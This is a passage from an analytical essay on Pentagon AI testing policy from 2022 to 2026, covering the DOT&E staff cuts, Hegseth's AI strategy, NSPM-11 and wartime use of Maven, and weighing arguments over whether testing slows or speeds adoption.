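Pinelis's colleagues mostly tried to make responsible AI easier to do. Diane Staheli, the CDAO's chief of responsible AI, had led the department's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* to publication, according to the CDAO. At the June 2022 symposium, Staheli wanted to streamline development from concept to finished system so that developers could easily apply each responsible AI tool along the way, GovCIO Media reported. Patel, who had held the equivalent job at the JAIC, wanted people to stop at certain points in that process to discuss a system's social effects, with more attention to privacy and safety. Those conversations take time, so they speed up a program only when they reveal a problem that would have taken longer to fix later.

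The National Academies committee concluded in 2023 that the Air Force didn't need to sacrifice speed to follow responsible AI principles. This was the committee's judgment, not a measured result, and in the same chapter it acknowledged that balancing fast fielding against thorough testing is hard.

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, rejected the choice between speed and safety. "Safety is critical because unsafe systems are ineffective systems," she said in November 2023, according to the US Department of Defense. In February 2024 she told a technology and defense industry audience that the department needed both, adding, "We don't have the luxury of choosing one or the other," Inside Defense reported. She repeated the point that October, according to the US Department of Defense's *Hicks Highlights DOD's Commitment to Responsible AI Use* (2024). Her argument is a good reason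 to want both, but a program manager with one test team and a deadline may still have to choose.

Matthew Johnson, a later chief of responsible AI, made the adoption claim more directly than Pinelis had. He wrote in a slide in *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025) that "ensuring warfighter trust catalyzes adoption," and his team's slogan was "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First". According to the slides, the office hoped to save time with its Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of online assessments and technical tools that filters questions by a person's role, and with an online portal that lets programs reuse one another's tools and evidence. Johnson listed a shortage of assurance staff among the main constraints and planned more automation.

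For programs with little time, the toolkit has a rapid deployment version that shows only the most essential questions. Johnson's slides don't include figures for how much time any of these measures save. Reusing another program's evidence can save work without lowering the standard if the two systems and their uses are similar enough. The rapid version saves time by omitting questions, so its value depends on whether those questions would have uncovered anything important.

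## The Pentagon's effort to cut testing delays, 2025 to 2026

Pinelis and her colleagues had tried to reduce delays by making testing quicker. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instead began shrinking the office that oversees operational testing, and he later gave officials the power to waive some test requirements.

### The cut at DOT&E

Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), on May 27, 2025. He wrote that an internal review had found that DOT&E had redundant functions that went beyond what the law required and affected the department's ability to deploy the best systems quickly. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and allowed seven days to send layoff notices to everyone else and for contracting officers to end its contractor support. He estimated the savings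 at more than $300 million a year but didn't name a system that the office had delayed.

Estimates of the cut vary with what people count. A defense official told DefenseScoop that DOT&E had 94 staff beforehand, 82 of them civilians, so the cut to 45 removed about half the staff. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, former DOT&E directors Schmidt and Guertin (2025) put the loss at 80 percent of the office's resources, a figure that may include the contractors. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that authorized civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 and then rose to 45 by January 2026. The department had restored a quarter of the lost civilian posts within eight months.

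DOT&E also cut the number of programs it oversees from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO attributed this to several factors, so the staff cut may explain only part of it. The oversight list includes ships, trucks and aircraft, so the drop doesn't measure how much AI testing stopped. GAO also asked whether DOT&E needs an explicit requirement to oversee classified programs and those on the "middle tier" route, a faster way to buy weapons. Without one, a fast-tracked program may reach troops without an independent review of its tests.

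### Testing as a "blocker"

The administration had by then renamed the department the Department of War. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Hegseth called for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, security authorizations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. He evidently counted testing itself among the causes of delay, rather than obstacles to testing such as a shortage of test ranges, because he ended the list with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth repeated much of the list that month at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas and said, "we are blowing up these barriers".

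A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by law. It could not cancel the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons. The department's manual on operational testing of AI, then only thirteen months old, is policy rather than law, so the board could presumably waive parts of it.

Hegseth also told the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the latest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. He didn't say how much testing should fit into the 30 days. Scoring a model with a test harness takes hours, but watching a few analysts work with it for several weeks, as Harvey had proposed in 2022, would take most of the month.

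In his SpaceX speech, Hegseth redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and lawfully. He said, "Gone are the days of equitable AI," dropping one of the five principles Pinelis's office had worked to apply.

The number of models to test then grew. On May 1, 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on using its Claude model, the department raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. They say it didn't expand its evaluation staff or infrastructure to match.

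President Trump's June 5 memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), was more favorable to testing than Hegseth's strategy. Trump called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also ordered "rigorous" measures, including testing, to make sure AI systems work and are secure. He gave officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review. He also asked for a plan that should include an AI test range if Congress funds it.

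The memorandum has no one-month deadline for deploying new models, although Kane and Chaudhry write that it does. Trump asked for frontier models to be available "without delay", and the 30-day figure comes from Hegseth's January strategy. Their complaint that nobody is clearly responsible for assurance is better founded. Trump told the Secretary of War (working through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence to submit the test methods, but he didn't name an office to test the models or set aside money for testing.

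### The officials' case for speed

Hegseth bases his case on the harm that waiting can do in a war. He wrote in the Department of War strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

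The pace of commercial AI strengthens the argument. If a vendor replaces its model every three months and the department takes two months to test each version, troops have the current model for only one month in three. The rest of the time, they use an older one that the testers understand better. Even someone who cares strongly about reliability could consider this a bad trade. Shanahan warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI left without updates in a conflict becomes outdated and can end up "worse than not having AI in the first place".

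Hegseth also wanted to put AI in operators' hands, collect their feedback "within days not years" and update the software faster than an enemy can adapt. A test range can imitate an enemy's jamming, but it can't reproduce tactics the enemy hasn't devised yet. The testers largely agree. Carroll Quade, whom Hegseth had put in charge of DOT&E, wrote in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible". Quade planned to draw on data from troops' use of early versions. Schmidt and Guertin, who opposed the staff cut, also wanted frontline units to become "living testbeds", provided the trials were controlled and reversible.

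Software is easier to correct after release than a ship's hull. If a logistics model orders the wrong part, the mechanic notices when the box arrives, and developers can fix the model for everyone. For such a system, the delay from a long test before release may do more harm than the mistakes the test would prevent.

Targeting is harder to learn from. After a strike on a building, the unit may never find out whether the model had identified it correctly, and a software update can't undo the strike. Even so, with so many targets, checking the model's accuracy would take fairly little work. Analysts could estimate it to within five percentage points by checking about 400 randomly chosen identifications against better evidence, but only if somebody kept the records and had that evidence.

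Hegseth ordered the CDAO to measure how much units use each AI system and how it affects their missions, and he said future funding would depend mainly on those measures. Usage alone would be a poor guide, because analysts who trust a system too much will use it heavily.

Some people who want better testing also agree with part of the complaint about slow process. Josh Wallin, who wrote CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), worried at its launch event about the department "getting bogged down in process". He said an AI system for personnel matters should face very different tests from a weapon. He blamed the delay on treating them alike, a problem officials could fix without waiving a test for the weapon. At the same event, seven weeks before the DOT&E cut, Shanahan suggested that specially qualified people in units might test updates during a war instead of sending them back to a central facility.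 He also called it "risky" to argue that the United States will lose to China unless it fields AI as fast as possible.

### The reply that distrust costs time

Schmidt and Guertin explicitly argued the opposite in September 2025, writing that cutting testing "can actually slow down the adoption of new technology" because commanders hesitate to rely on systems whose limits they don't know. Both had led DOT&E, so they knew the subject well, but they were also defending their former office. They didn't give an example of a commander who had hesitated or say how long the hesitation lasted.

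In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry applied their warning about bypassed systems to the 30-day target, because it leaves less time to find out how a model fails. They thought Trump's planned test methods, computing resources and reserve of outside experts would speed up adoption if Congress paid for them, because "a commander only fields what has passed a test they trust".

They also warned that a fluent model offering precise coordinates can lead operators to defer to it too much. The two warnings concern opposite errors, but an analyst could easily make both, relying on the model for a month and then abandoning it after one bad mistake. During that month, poor testing doesn't slow adoption and may even help it. A short war could be mostly over by then, so the danger of too much trust may matter more than the time lost to distrust.

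Their position is close to Pinelis's, although she had no part in the article. Like her, they want justified confidence rather than just more trust, but they go further and say outright that good tests would speed up adoption.

Kane and Chaudhry also put more weight on independence. They want a separate check that can't be relaxed to meet a deadline, with part of the work done outside the Pentagon, and they particularly object to the department's reliance on vendor-supplied benchmarks. Pinelis's testers at the JAIC, by contrast, worked inside the product team. A targeting system probably needs both kinds of tester, because embedded testers can get faults fixed sooner and outside testers have less reason to overlook them.

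After the DOT&E cut, Pinelis spoke about testing on a panel described in *Industry and Academia Emphasize Vital Role of T&E*, an undated article from AFCEA, the military communications and electronics association. She said the government should enforce a set of testing policies. She wanted developers to test AI systems early, so they could fix mistakes before building on them, and then often and repeatably. She also asked for simulations that combine live and virtual testing, and for somewhere to store the results.

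On the same panel, Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who now directs a robotics center at George Mason University, attacked the reduction in government testing and warned that "warfighters are going to die". AFCEA reports no comment from Pinelis on the cut. She has no known public response to the January strategy or the June memorandum either.

### What wartime use shows

The war with Iran is the officials' best evidence that AI can spread quickly through real operations. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Maven's roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours came at more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 Iraq invasion, and the whole campaign reached 13,000 strikes. They report that the program has since claimed 5,000 targets in a single day.

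But Maven is a weak example of what skipping tests can achieve. The program was nine years old by then, and Pinelis had directed its early testing. The Claude model inside it was newer, but the published figures don't separate Claude's contribution from the rest of Maven's, and they measure output rather than accuracy. The only public accuracy figures are still those from 2024, and Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications during the campaign were right.

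At 5,000 targets a day, the system produces one about every 17 seconds. If an analyst spent ten minutes checking each target, the checks would take about 830 hours a day, or roughly 70 analysts on twelve-hour shifts. The department could probably find 70 analysts, but fielding a faster model doesn't add any. US targeting doctrine also calls for an estimate of civilian harm and a legal review before a commander approves a strike, which require more people.

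Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated its error rate at 10 percent, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged, and reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of the account. If the account is broadly right, the army heavily used a system its own officers knew was often wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that operators bypass unreliable AI.

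A US strike on an Iranian school during the war killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than to a discrete AI error. Testing the model alone would probably not have caught those faults, but an operational test of the whole targeting process might have.

Their older example is the Patriot air defense system, whose batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, killing three aircrew. The Patriot crews had learned to trust the system's largely automatic mode and had no way to question it when its assumptions failed. But the Patriot was a mature system with decades of testing behind it, so the example also shows that even long testing can miss the conditions that matter.

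Reports from outside the war are mixed. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" and taken a huge burden off analysts (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). He also said that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" and that vendors have kept overpromising it. On the same panel, Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, called AI an aid to people rather than a replacement and saw the most benefit in routine work such as personnel and logistics. Neither official gave figures, so Damchik's praise doesn't show whether target recognition has become more accurate or only faster.

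Hegseth gave seven of the strategy's showcase projects six months, until July 2026, to hold their first demonstrations with users. They missed the deadline, and by mid-August the department had not reported their status, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The projects had the Pentagon's most senior backing and a board to waive rules for them, so something other than testing rules probably delayed them.

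Kane and Chaudhry suggest several possible causes of delay. An engineer waits most of a year for a security clearance. Accrediting a Pentagon-owned computing facility takes six to eighteen months, and in a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers, none reported getting an authority to operate in under six months. Kane and Chaudhry would let fast-changing models onto networks with provisional security approval but still test whether the models work. A program delayed mainly by its security review would save far more time with provisional approval than by skipping an accuracy test that takes a few days.

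### Testing capacity and the missing comparison

Shanahan said in April 2025 that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI, and the evidence since then mostly supports him. In its March 2026 report, DOT&E asked for "significant and sustained investments" in test infrastructure and for advanced training for testers. It also wanted to merge contractor, developmental and operational testing as far as possible, to field systems sooner. The report's introduction doesn't estimate how much time this would save. The proposal is close to what Pinelis had suggested in 2021, though DOT&E now has half its former staff.

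The CDAO's responsible AI office began building clearer test processes in spring 2026 and then lost staff to a buyout program and a return-to-office order, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Congress had authorized a testing sandbox, an evaluation team drawn from across the department and a committee to oversee AI. Kane and Chaudhry found in August that the department had set up none of the three, although the deadlines had passed.

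Public research doesn't fill the gap. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* counted 8,208 studies of benchmarks for large language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022. Only about 2 percent concerned defense, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biosecurity. The count comes from a simple search of a public archive, so it leaves out classified tests. CSIS was also proposing its own defense benchmark project.

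CSIS recommends "uplift studies," in which people do the same task with and without AI and researchers measure the difference. The 18th Airborne Corps did something similar in 2024 when it scored Maven against human analysts. Such studies can show whether the AI helps, but not whether early testing gets it into use sooner.

To learn whether early testing with users slows or speeds adoption, researchers would need to compare similar systems that had and hadn't gone through it, and record how long each took to reach units and how many people were still using it six months later. Hegseth didn't cite such a comparison in his strategy, and neither did Schmidt and Guertin or Kane and Chaudhry. The usage figures that Hegseth ordered from the CDAO could supply part of the data, but the department would also need to record what testing each system went through before release.
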